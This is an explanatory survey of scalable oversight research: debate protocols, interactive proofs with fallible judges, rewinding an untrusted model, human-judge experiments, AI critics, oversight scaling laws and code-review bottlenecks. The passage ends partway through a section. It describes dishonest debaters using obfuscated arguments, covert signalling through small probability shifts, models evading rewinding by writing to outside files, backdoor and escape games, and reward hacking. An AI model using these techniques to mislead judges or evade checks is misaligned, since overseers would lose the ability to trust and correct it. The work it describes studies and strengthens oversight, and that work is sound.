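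### Errors that neither side can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on their tests of debate and described a more serious problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often produce a long argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

Suppose Alice claims that a 2,000-digit number is prime, when it is really the product of two 1,000-digit primes. She says that it has no factor in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. Bob knows from a fast mathematical test that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and in this example the judge cannot follow it. Bob therefore knows that one of Alice's two statements is false, but not which one. If he guesses which to dispute, and keeps guessing as the range shrinks, he will almost certainly end up disputing a true statement and lose.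 Alice can win without knowing the factors either.

If the judge let Bob win whenever he insisted that there was an error somewhere, honest debaters would start to lose, because Bob could say the same about any long, correct argument.

The problem is likely to be worse for AI systems than the example suggests, because much of a trained model's knowledge comes from patterns in data. A model might correctly predict that a molecule is toxic because it resembles thousands of other toxic molecules, but have no chain of reasoning to show a judge. Its opponent could give a detailed chemical argument that the molecule is safe, and the model might be unable to find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano had no fix, and they thought the problem might limit amplification as much as debate.

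### Repairs for debate

Fixing the steps in advance is one way to block such arguments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) assumes that people can write the task as a procedure, some of whose steps require a human judgement. Alice has to follow that procedure and cannot invent an argument. Bob can carry it out too, so he can tell which step is wrong. The method is "doubly efficient" because neither the honest debater nor the judge needs unlimited computing power. The debater with the correct answer has the higher expected reward even when its running time is limited.

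*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) describes the version for human judgements that vary. At each step, Alice reports the probability that the answer is "yes", for example that 70% of people would call a certain sentence misleading. Alice and Bob then each supply a random number, and the two numbers are combined so that the step comes out as "yes" with the probability Alice gave. Neither can control the random result, which solves the problem of the thousand heads. Bob can stop the debate at any step and dispute the probability. The judge then samples human judgements for that step alone and compares the result with Alice's figure.

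The guarantee requires that small errors in the judgements have only a limited effect on the outcome. If every probability in the procedure shifts by one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must not shift by more than *K* points. The judge's work depends on *K* but not on the length of the procedure. Even if *K* is 1, however, the judge must be able to detect an error of one sixth of a percentage point, and the protocol prescribes about 20 million samples. A tighter proof would probably reduce this number, but measuring a proportion near 50% that precisely would still take hundreds of thousands of answers.

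For many questions, nobody can write down the procedure. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) again lets Alice, the prover, choose her own argument, but makes Bob's job easier. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one instead of having to say which is false. If Alice thinks an estimate is wrong, the debate continues on that subclaim.

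Suppose Alice's argument has a hundred steps, all of which must hold, and Bob believes one of them is false. He can give each step a 99% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, the whole argument then has only a 37% chance of being right. To defend it, Alice would have to show that some of his estimates are clearly too low, and she can't do that if she knows no more than he does about where the error is.

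But Bob can do the same to a correct argument. If all hundred steps are true and he rates each at 99%, each estimate is only one point too low, an error too small to expose, yet the estimated probability of the whole argument falls to 37%. The theorem therefore assumes that the honest side has a stable argument, whose conclusion survives small changes in the probabilities of its parts. Under this assumption, an honest debater can win with about as much computing power as a dishonest opponent. An argument that rests on many separate pieces of evidence may well be stable, but a long chain of deductions usually isn't. The protocol stops Alice from winning with an obfuscated argument, but she may also lose when she is right if her only argument is unstable.

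### When the judge makes mistakes

All of these proofs assume that the judge carries out the final check correctly. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) allows for a human judge who sometimes gets this check wrong. It uses only one AI system, because most people who check an answer do not have a second system to argue against it.

Suppose an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that a certain speaker's two sessions do not overlap. She draws one requirement at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with her records. Let *q* be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly executed check, and let *c* be the lowest chance that she executes the check correctly. A false claim fails at least whenever she checks correctly and the check exposes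 the error. It therefore passes with a probability of at most

1 − *c*(1 − *q*)

She multiplies these maximum probabilities across rounds. She accepts the claim once the product falls to the risk she is willing to take, say 5%, and rejects it at the first failed check. Zhang and colleagues prove that she will then accept a false claim at most 5% of the time, however the AI adapts its answers to her questions. They also prove a minimum chance of accepting a true claim. To calculate it, she multiplies the chance that the AI answers adequately by the chance that she checks correctly in each round, then multiplies the results across all rounds.

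The two guarantees conflict because every extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass but also makes a true claim more likely to fail. The table applies the formulas to an organiser who checks correctly 99% of the time and an AI that always answers adequately.

| Chance that a correct check exposes an error | Passed checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
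| 1 in 2 | 5 | 95% |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 302 | 5% |

A schedule with a hundred requirements and one conflict belongs in the last row. Small checks therefore help only if each has a good chance of exposing an error anywhere in the work. Zhang and colleagues give an example from the first row, a claimed product of two large tables of numbers. The judge multiplies both sides of the equation by a random column of zeros and ones, which takes much less arithmetic than computing the product. A wrong product fails this test at least half the time.

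In their example, five such tests meet the targets for both kinds of error, while one full multiplication narrowly misses the target for false acceptance. But they assumed how mentally demanding each job is. If the full multiplication is half as demanding as they assumed, it also meets both targets.

### Steering a judge with accurate statements

A judge may reach the right verdict and still pick up other beliefs that a debater wanted her to hold. Holland and colleagues give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. One debater, Alice, can prove that it is unsafe using evidence she selected to suggest that neglected maintenance is the cause. The judge has not asked about the cause, so nobody argues against that explanation.

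They prove a version of this for the 2023 protocol. Alice estimates her probabilities from samples, so the protocol has to tolerate small errors. She can use this tolerance to signal the hidden answer by shifting every probability slightly up if it is "yes" and slightly down if it is "no". If *K* is 1 and each shift is below 1/2,400, her chance of winning stays within about 1.3 percentage points of what the procedure would give. The information she reveals grows in proportion to the number of rounds and the square of the shift. With shifts of that size, she would need roughly six million rounds, ignoring constants, to reveal most of the hidden answer, so only very long debates are at risk.

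Their repair lets Bob challenge either a single error or the average error over a window of recent rounds. Random errors mostly cancel out in an average, but a constant bias does not. With a window of 10,000 rounds, the judge can detect a bias about 100 times smaller than she could in a single round. An unbiased Alice with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, while an Alice whose bias exceeds the threshold wins less than 1% of the time. The judge has to do more work to check the window.

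The bridge example is more worrying than the theorem. The theorem measures how much the record reveals about a hidden fact, not how much it misleads the judge. A hint about maintenance, for example, might be true and useful. The repair catches only a steady bias in reported numbers, so Alice can still steer the judge as a human advocate would, by choosing which true facts to mention.

### Questioning a model that cannot remember

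Debate also assumes that one of the two systems argues for the truth. This may not hold if both come from the same developer and share the same flaw. A classic theorem shows that a single untrusted system can convince a fast judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE. But the proof needs a formula for every step of the computation, so it fails when some steps are human judgements, for which nobody has a formula.

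*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by letting the judge rewind the AI, which she could not do with a human witness. She saves the model's state, asks a question, then restores the saved state and asks another. The restored state contains no record of the first question, so the model cannot adapt its second answer to it.

The model first works through the whole computation and commits to a long record of every intermediate result, including the human judgements it relied on, without sending the record to the judge. The judge saves the model's state at that point and restores it before each question about an entry, so the model's answers must be as consistent as if it had written the record down. The record uses an error-correcting code, which spreads each piece of information over many entries, so the judge can detect an inconsistent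 record by reading only a few. Finally, the judge picks some of the claimed human judgements at random and compares them with real ones.

The random sample is enough only if the computation is robust, meaning that changing a small share of the judgements does not change its result. Suppose changing up to 10% of them cannot change the result. If the model claims a false result, more than 10% of the judgements in its record must be wrong, and 30 random checks would miss all of them only about 4% of the time. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many judgements the computation uses.

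Guan and colleagues prove that an honest model always passes and that a dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, passes at most a third of the time. Each repetition of the check divides that maximum chance by three. After a one-time preparation, the judge's work depends mainly on the length of the question and answer and on how robust the computation is. An earlier protocol by Chen, Kalai and Xi also worked without a truthful system, but the judge had to do much more work.

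In a test of the method, a simple image classifier took the place of the human. It guessed a digit from six pixels of a picture, and the computation took a majority vote over as many as 67 million guesses. The judge had to check only about 76 of them to keep the chance of accepting a false result below one in a trillion. The model that produced the proof needed about 60 times as long as a direct calculation, but each guess took almost no computation. The extra work would have mattered much less if each guess had required a person or a large model.

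The guarantee fails if the model can store information somewhere that the judge does not rewind. For example, an agent could keep track of the questions by writing to an outside file or messaging another system. The robustness condition is also hard to meet. Guan and colleagues mention a model that reads hundreds of pages of a company's records to find out which laws the company broke. If only one page out of 500 proves the offence, a single false judgement changes the verdict, and 30 random checks would miss that judgement 94% of the time.

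### Assumptions about people and questions

No theorem can establish that real judges meet the error rates it assumes. Zhang and colleagues note that the proofs for debate, and for single systems such as the one by Chen, Kalai and Xi, treat human judgements as correct by definition. Their own proof allows for mistakes, but the value of *c* has to come from outside the proof, and it must hold for every answer the AI could give, including an accurate answer presented confusingly. Trials with human judges measure average accuracy, which may be much higher than accuracy against a system trying to cause mistakes.

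A judge's error rate can also change with the difficulty of the questions. Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, about its answers. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 67% of the right initial answers and 15% of the wrong ones without any change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set, it accepted 25% of the right ones and 32% of the wrong ones. Haiku chose what to ask and did not follow the protocol, so these figures do not test the theorems. They do show that a judge's error rate on easier questions can be a misleading guide to its error rate on harder ones.

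The theorems also assume that the question has a correct answer that a judge can reach in small steps. Zhang and colleagues exclude preferences and contested judgements for this reason. Suppose the drug-trial group has to decide whether learning the result a year earlier justifies a higher risk of injury to patients. People might accept each of ten small increases in risk but reject the total, in which case the answer would depend on how the debaters split the question.

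Predictions raise a different difficulty. Irving and colleagues point out that two systems cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin. Similarly, if Alice and Bob disagree about whether the drug will still be safe after ten years of use, the judge can check the studies they cite and the arithmetic in their forecasts. But however often they narrow the disagreement, part of it will concern patients who have not taken the drug yet.

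## How much more accurate are human judges with AI help?

Experiments can measure how often a real person, with an AI's help, reaches the right verdict, which theorems about debate and similar methods cannot. But oversight matters most on questions that people cannot answer, and on those questions nobody can tell whether the judge was right.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this, called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who come in only at the end to mark the results.

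In Cotra's example, a group with no medical training would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or textbooks. The model has learned from more medical research than any clinician has, but also from debunked studies and uninformed social media posts, so the group can't simply trust it. Clinicians would then judge how well the group had done.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simple version in 2022, using answer keys instead of the experts. Five people answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and another five had five minutes to answer each question about a 5,000-word story. Each person answered 100 questions while chatting with an AI assistant and another 100 alone.

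| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than people alone or the model alone, which most human-AI teams fail to do. They had learned to mostly trust the model on facts, but not on arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They asked about each answer option in a fresh conversation to see whether its answers contradicted each other. For the stories, they asked for quotations they could look up.

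The conditions were favourable, though. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real overseer never does. The researchers also dropped the best participant from each of the two groups of five, because those two had beaten the model without help. Nobody had told the assistant to mislead anyone. Even so, participants became overconfident. Their combined vote reached the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but was right on only 81% of those.

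### Debates about a story

Debate is a harsher test because one side always argues for a wrong answer. The first experiments found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds per question to choose between two answers, with the text in front of them. On the largest group, about half of the questions, they were right 68.0% of the time with the text alone and 73.3% when they also saw quotations the writers had chosen. Adding the writers' arguments lowered this slightly, to 71.7%. DeepMind's fact-checkers later also gained from quoted evidence but not from the AI's reasoning.

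One possible reason was that the two arguments did not respond to each other. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues added rebuttals and gave 16 carefully selected judges up to five minutes per judgement. The judges were right 72.2% of the time when they saw the arguments and rebuttals, and 74.8% of the time when they saw only quotations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

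Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed the set-up so that judges could not read the story at all but could question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked, for a small deduction from their score. Debaters could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

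The comparison was consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed the adviser would score 50%.

A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, repeated the comparison with AI debaters. They trained 30 judges, kept the best 21 and collected 953 judgements in the final test. The table sets the two studies side by side. (Michael and colleagues did not test unaided judges, but the judges' opening estimates were almost all close to 50%.)

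| Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Having read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

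The last column shows the size of the knowledge gap. With debate, the judges in Michael et al. closed about 80% of it, and the human judges in Khan et al. closed nearly all of it. The participants in Bowman et al., who had only a chat assistant, closed 55% on exam questions and 63% on stories.

GPT-4 did badly as a debater in 2023 because it offered less than half as much quoted evidence as people did and often repeated itself. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges who questioned a GPT-4 consultant were right 74% of the time when it defended the right answer and 87% of the time when it defended the wrong one, compared with 60% when a human consultant defended the wrong one. In about half of the mistakes in human consultancies, the judge failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have every reason to supply.

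If that explanation is right, better arguers should make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Khan and colleagues tested this by having a model write up to 16 versions of each argument and a second model pick the version most likely to convince a judge. Neither process used the correct answers. Judges did become more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, and less accurate as consultants did. Both debaters improved, but the one defending the truth improved more, probably because the story contained better quotations for that side. The judges in this test were all AI models, so it is indirect evidence about people.

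Human judges who could question the debaters were exactly as accurate as those who only read a finished transcript, even though asking questions should have let them pursue whatever they were unsure about.

### Why hiding the text matters

Suppose two debaters disagree about a story in which an alien ship has captured some passengers. One says the ship wants to deliver them safely to its masters, and the other says it wants to deliver them to bounty hunters. If the judge hasn't read the story, a single genuine quotation in which the ship explains that its masters only want to examine the passengers nearly settles the question. The debate helps her by supplying a fact she lacked, without requiring her to follow any difficult reasoning.

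This works only if the judge can trust the quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that if she had no tool to verify them, the dishonest debater could invent a different story without her being able to tell.

With a physics problem, the judge may already have all the relevant information. The debaters have no hidden text to quote, so they can help only by reasoning better than she does, and she has to be able to tell good reasoning from bad. This is much closer to supervising a more capable system.

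*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks of 128 questions each, using AI models in place of human judges. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on every task. On tasks where an article was hidden from the judges, all but the weakest judge also did better with debate than when answering alone. But they did better still when they could read the article, so debate conveyed only part of the information.

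On text-only tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, such as mathematics, logic and science questions, the gains over answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 improved slightly, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear change. Gemma 7B did better alone, perhaps because it was too weak to use the debate. Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, also did better alone. A 2026 study by Elasky and colleagues found that debate without hidden information helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

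Some of debate's advantage over consultancy comes just from hearing both sides. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates this from the effect of rebuttal by also showing an AI judge two consultants who argue for opposite answers without responding to each other. On easier questions, the judge was right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two and 82.5% with a debate, so rebuttal added almost nothing. On harder questions, the figures were 56.7%, 62.0% and 65.7%, and rebuttal accounted for more of the gain.

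Consultancy is also an unusually weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half of the time, unlike real assistants. *Confirmation bias* notes that it is difficult to give useful help to a judge who already has the output of an AI known to be right most of the time. Kenton and colleagues therefore also tested cases where the model defended the answer it would have chosen, which was correct on 84% of the text-only questions with nothing hidden from the judge. On these questions, the strongest judge was about equally accurate with debate and consultancy, and weaker judges were less accurate with debate than with consultancy.

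Debate may still be useful, because the two methods failed on different questions. Judges agreed with the model's correct choices a little more often in consultancy, but noticed its wrong choices far more often in debate. A company that wants the most correct answers today might reasonably prefer consultancy. For training, noticing the model's mistakes matters more, because an overseer who approves them teaches the model to repeat them.

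### Disputed claims and specialist science

People usually have opinions about real questions already, unlike readers of an unfamiliar story. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge 121 claims about COVID-19. Half of the judges held mainstream views of the disease and half held sceptical ones. The AI, GPT-4o, had reference sources that the judges could not see. Each judge gave a verdict before and after a debate or a consultancy.

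| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The consultant did the most harm to the accuracy of people with mainstream views. When it argued against a correct answer they had given, they kept that answer only 39.5% of the time. Their sound general beliefs about a subject evidently did little to protect them from a well-argued false claim about a detail.

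In the newest large study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues removed the hidden sources. They recruited 507 people without specialist knowledge as judges and had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about ten developments in science and technology. They made sure that about half of the judges started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic airliners never existed. A judge who believes this will probably also believe that American policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research, when in fact it restricted an existing market.

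Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a consultant. The authors call the first change a substantial improvement, and it is statistically significant, but much of it reflects the low starting point. Judges who ignored the debate and tossed a coin would have gone from 41% to about 50%. The final accuracy of 57.6% is more informative, and it leaves judges wrong on more than four questions in ten. It is also a rough estimate, because the debate percentages fit a group of only 92 people, with 38 right before the debate and 53 after.

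Other groups in the study also read debates before a discussion. One rose from 52.0% to 63.0% and another from 50.5% to 54.3%, though neither change was statistically significant. The true benefit may therefore be closer to ten points than sixteen.

Combining several people's verdicts worked better than relying on one. When the researchers weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy. Low confidence was a useful sign that a verdict might be wrong. Across two of the groups, judges were right 61.3% of the time overall but 74.0% of the time when they were at least 75% sure.

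Researchers could measure the gap in ability for the stories because they knew how well people did after reading the text. Carro and colleagues relied on general benchmarks and on recruiting non-experts, so nobody knows how much better Claude was than its judges on these particular topics. This makes the 57.6% hard to compare with Khan and colleagues' 88%. Claude Opus 4.5 is also weaker than the best models of late 2026, which people might find harder to judge.

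Weaker AI models were unreliable substitutes for human judges. When their instructions didn't give them a belief to hold, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% after reading the debates, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79% and that of the very small Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. But even before the debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were far more accurate than the human judges. That comparison is a little unfair to the humans, since the researchers had chosen many of them for their false beliefs. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the human judges had been much more accurate than the AI judges.

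### Critics that point out errors

An AI can also help a judge by pointing out possible errors, as in Leike's method for checking code, without defending an answer of its own. In 2022 Saunders and colleagues tested written critiques of this kind. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary, the critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed.

OpenAI applied the idea to code with a model called CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). To evaluate it, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then ranked critiques of that code. They knew what a good critique should mention because they had planted the bugs themselves.

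Critics of this kind sometimes report bugs that do not exist, so the contractors recorded separately whether a critique was comprehensive and whether it contained invented bugs or nitpicks. A critique that correctly describes a serious bug but adds a false claim is probably more useful than one that makes two accurate but trivial complaints, even though a simple count of errors would rank it lower.

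Developers have to choose how readily a critic should report a bug. Suppose 20 programs out of 100 contain a serious bug. On a strict setting, the critic reports 12 of these bugs and 3 that don't exist. On a looser setting, it reports 18 of them and 42 that don't exist. The looser setting finds six more real bugs, but the reviewer has to check 60 reports instead of 15, and 70% of the 60 are false. If she believes one in ten of the false reports, she will also change about four pieces of code that worked.

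The better choice depends on how easily she can dismiss a false alarm. If the critic has to supply an input that makes the program fail, she can run the program on it and immediately discard most of the invented bugs, so the bolder critic is clearly better. But if the critic says that a trial's main outcome is badly chosen, no quick test will settle it, and she may spend an hour on a false alarm and still not be sure it was one.

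### What happens as the gap in ability grows

None of the studies with human judges varied the gap in ability step by step. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this with AI models as overseers. They set up games between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and gave each model a rating for each role, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is *d* points below its opponent's, its chance of winning is

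1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

The chance of winning is 50% when the ratings are equal and about 9% for the side rated 400 points lower. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability as measured by Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of AI models.

Results differed a great deal between games. In debates, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In a game about hidden malicious code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the inspectors, because stronger attackers more often wrote a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to spot.

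Engels and colleagues then considered nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which is then trusted to check a still stronger one. Splitting a large gap makes each step easier, but every step has to succeed. For example, if the final system is 500 points above the first overseer in general ability and the game gives overseers a 200-point advantage, a single overseer is effectively 300 points behind and wins 15% of the time. With one model in between, each overseer is only 50 points behind and wins 43% of the time, so both succeed 18% of the time. With two models in between, each step succeeds 55% of the time, but all three succeed only 16% of the time. Two steps therefore work best in this example, but only slightly better than one.

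For a gap of 400 points in general ability, they estimated that nested oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate. The figure was 13.5% in Mafia, a game in which players try to identify a secret killer among them, 10.0% for malicious code and 9.4% in a simulated escape by an AI. Success fell further when the overseen system was stronger. Debate's lead is smaller than it looks, because a judge choosing randomly between two answers would be right half of the time, while finding hidden code or stopping an escape by luck is harder.

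AI companies do not yet seem to depend on these methods. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading laboratory using them in production. Researchers have begun to test them in training, where the judge's verdict becomes the model's reward, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026). Early results are mixed. Carro and colleagues cite two 2026 experiments. In one, training with debate reduced reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). In the other, it improved mathematical reasoning, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

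Engels and colleagues' percentages can't be used to predict how well human overseers would do, because no person played these games and people have no rating on the same scale. But nested oversight needs overseers that improve along with the systems they check. A developer can replace an AI judge with a better one every few months, while a human judge can improve only through practice and better tools.

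## How much AI work can people check, and what does checking cost?

Even a judge who never made a mistake could read only a limited amount in a day. Suppose an AI agent writes 50 tokens a second around the clock. (A token is a word or a piece of one, and in English it averages about three-quarters of a word.) In a day the agent writes

50 × 0.75 × 86,400 ≈ 3.2 million words

A person who reads 250 words a minute for six hours gets through 90,000 words, less than 3% of what one agent wrote. It would take 36 people to read all of it, and they would have no time to look anything up.

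Some organisations already have about that much AI labour per person. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. That is nearly 25 hours of agent work, equivalent to one agent running day and night for each researcher.

Real agents write less than 3.2 million words a day because they spend time waiting for programs to finish. Much of what they write is drafts, logs and reasoning, so a reviewer who reads only the finished code needs far less time. But she may not see what the agent tried, assumed or left out.

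### How human steps limit speed

Amdahl's law, which the computer scientist Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 for machines with many processors, gives the overall gain when only part of a job gets faster. If a fraction *h* of the original time stays human and the rest runs *k* times faster, the whole job runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*k*)

Suppose a project used to take people 100 days, and they still do 10 days of that work themselves. AI does the other 90 days' work 100 times faster, in 0.9 days. The project now takes 10.9 days, which is about nine times faster. Even if the AI took no time, the project would still take 10 days, so the speedup can't exceed a factor of ten.

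Human work now takes up 92% of the project's time. Another tenfold improvement in the AI would save less than a day, while giving the AI half of the remaining human work would save about five days. A company that wants to finish sooner will therefore look at the human steps first.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) puts writing and testing code at roughly 25–35% of software development work. The rest is review, understanding requirements, debugging, meetings and documentation. If AI did all the writing and testing instantly but people still spent as long on the rest, development would be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast.

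Amdahl's law assumes that the human part stays the same size, but review grows with the amount of work to check. Delays can also grow much faster than the workload. Suppose a reviewer can handle ten changes a day, and changes arrive at random and vary in length. In the simplest standard model of a queue, a change takes an average of half a day to get through when eight arrive each day, and two days when 9.5 arrive. A 19% increase in workload therefore quadruples the delay. At ten a day, the queue grows without limit.

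### From code written to software released

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much AI's gains shrink by the time a product is finished, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many developers who appear not to use AI today use it privately.

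The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives the estimated effect of adopting all three.

| Measure of output | Multiple of the level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
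| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to human bottlenecks, such as reviewing pull requests and launching apps. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. This number measures how easily one can replace the other. At zero, production needs the two in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs one frame and two wheels. At very high values, either can almost fully replace the other.

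An elasticity of substitution of 0.25 means that extra code is a poor substitute for human effort. In the standard formula, if both inputs count equally and human effort stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%, and unlimited code raises it by only 26%.

The fall from 17.3 to 1.3 probably exaggerates the bottleneck, because an agent may write far more lines than a person would for the same function. The fall from pull requests to releases is more informative, but the 30% gain in releases comes only from the two earlier generations. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because those agents can't release software directly. Quartz (2026) adds that code written today may ship months later, so some of the gap may close with time.

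These figures also don't separate review from the other human stages, but testimony from people who do the work does. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* quotes Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, who said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, and that verification, code review and security had become the bottlenecks.

Removing them would not guarantee more useful software. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces and found more new apps overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four.

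### Code review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied review directly. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that sells analytics on engineering teams, and compared firms that adopted AI coding agents at different times. The November version of their paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms between January 2021 and August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives its main estimates:

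| Measure | Change after a firm adopts coding agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved (finished pieces of work) | +13.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Length of the review itself | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |

The increase in finished work is only borderline significant, and it is above the 12% maximum in the August version of the paper, which used 718 firms and data up to March 2026. That version also had lower estimates for lines of code (30%) and pull requests (23%). Better agents in the spring and summer may explain the difference, but so may the change in the sample of firms.

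Chen and Stratton estimate that, at the firms in their paper, labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent on coding fell by 22.7%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly. Two days before discussing the paper, Woodruff had written that most teams approve large amounts of AI code without reading it, but he withdrew that claim because these firms reviewed more.

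Woodruff attributes the gap between 35.7% more submissions and 13.7% more finished work to problems that reviewers caught. The August version found that more code updates needed revision after agents arrived, which gives this some support. But the gap would also appear if agents split the same work into smaller pull requests, or if engineers used agents for small improvements that nobody had listed as an issue.

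Stable bug reports are also weak evidence of stable quality, because the data do not include outages. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed said their employer began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after it caused outages. The data also come from firms that pay for engineering analytics, which may be more careful than most.

Hiring more reviewers would have a limited effect. People already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, so a firm's capacity depends on how many of its staff know each part of the system. Programmers usually get to know code by working on it. If they now spend a quarter less time working on it, fewer of them may be able to review it in a few years.

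Many firms have turned to AI to help with review. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and managers by the publisher LeadDev. In the survey, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code those agents had written. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 45% called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and benefits from that last answer. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79.1% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

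### Less comment per line in open-source AI projects

The evidence from public AI projects is less reassuring. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* compared pull requests from 224 organisations that develop AI in the open, using the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, and the three quarters up to June 2026. By the later period, the median regular contributor was submitting 183% more code.

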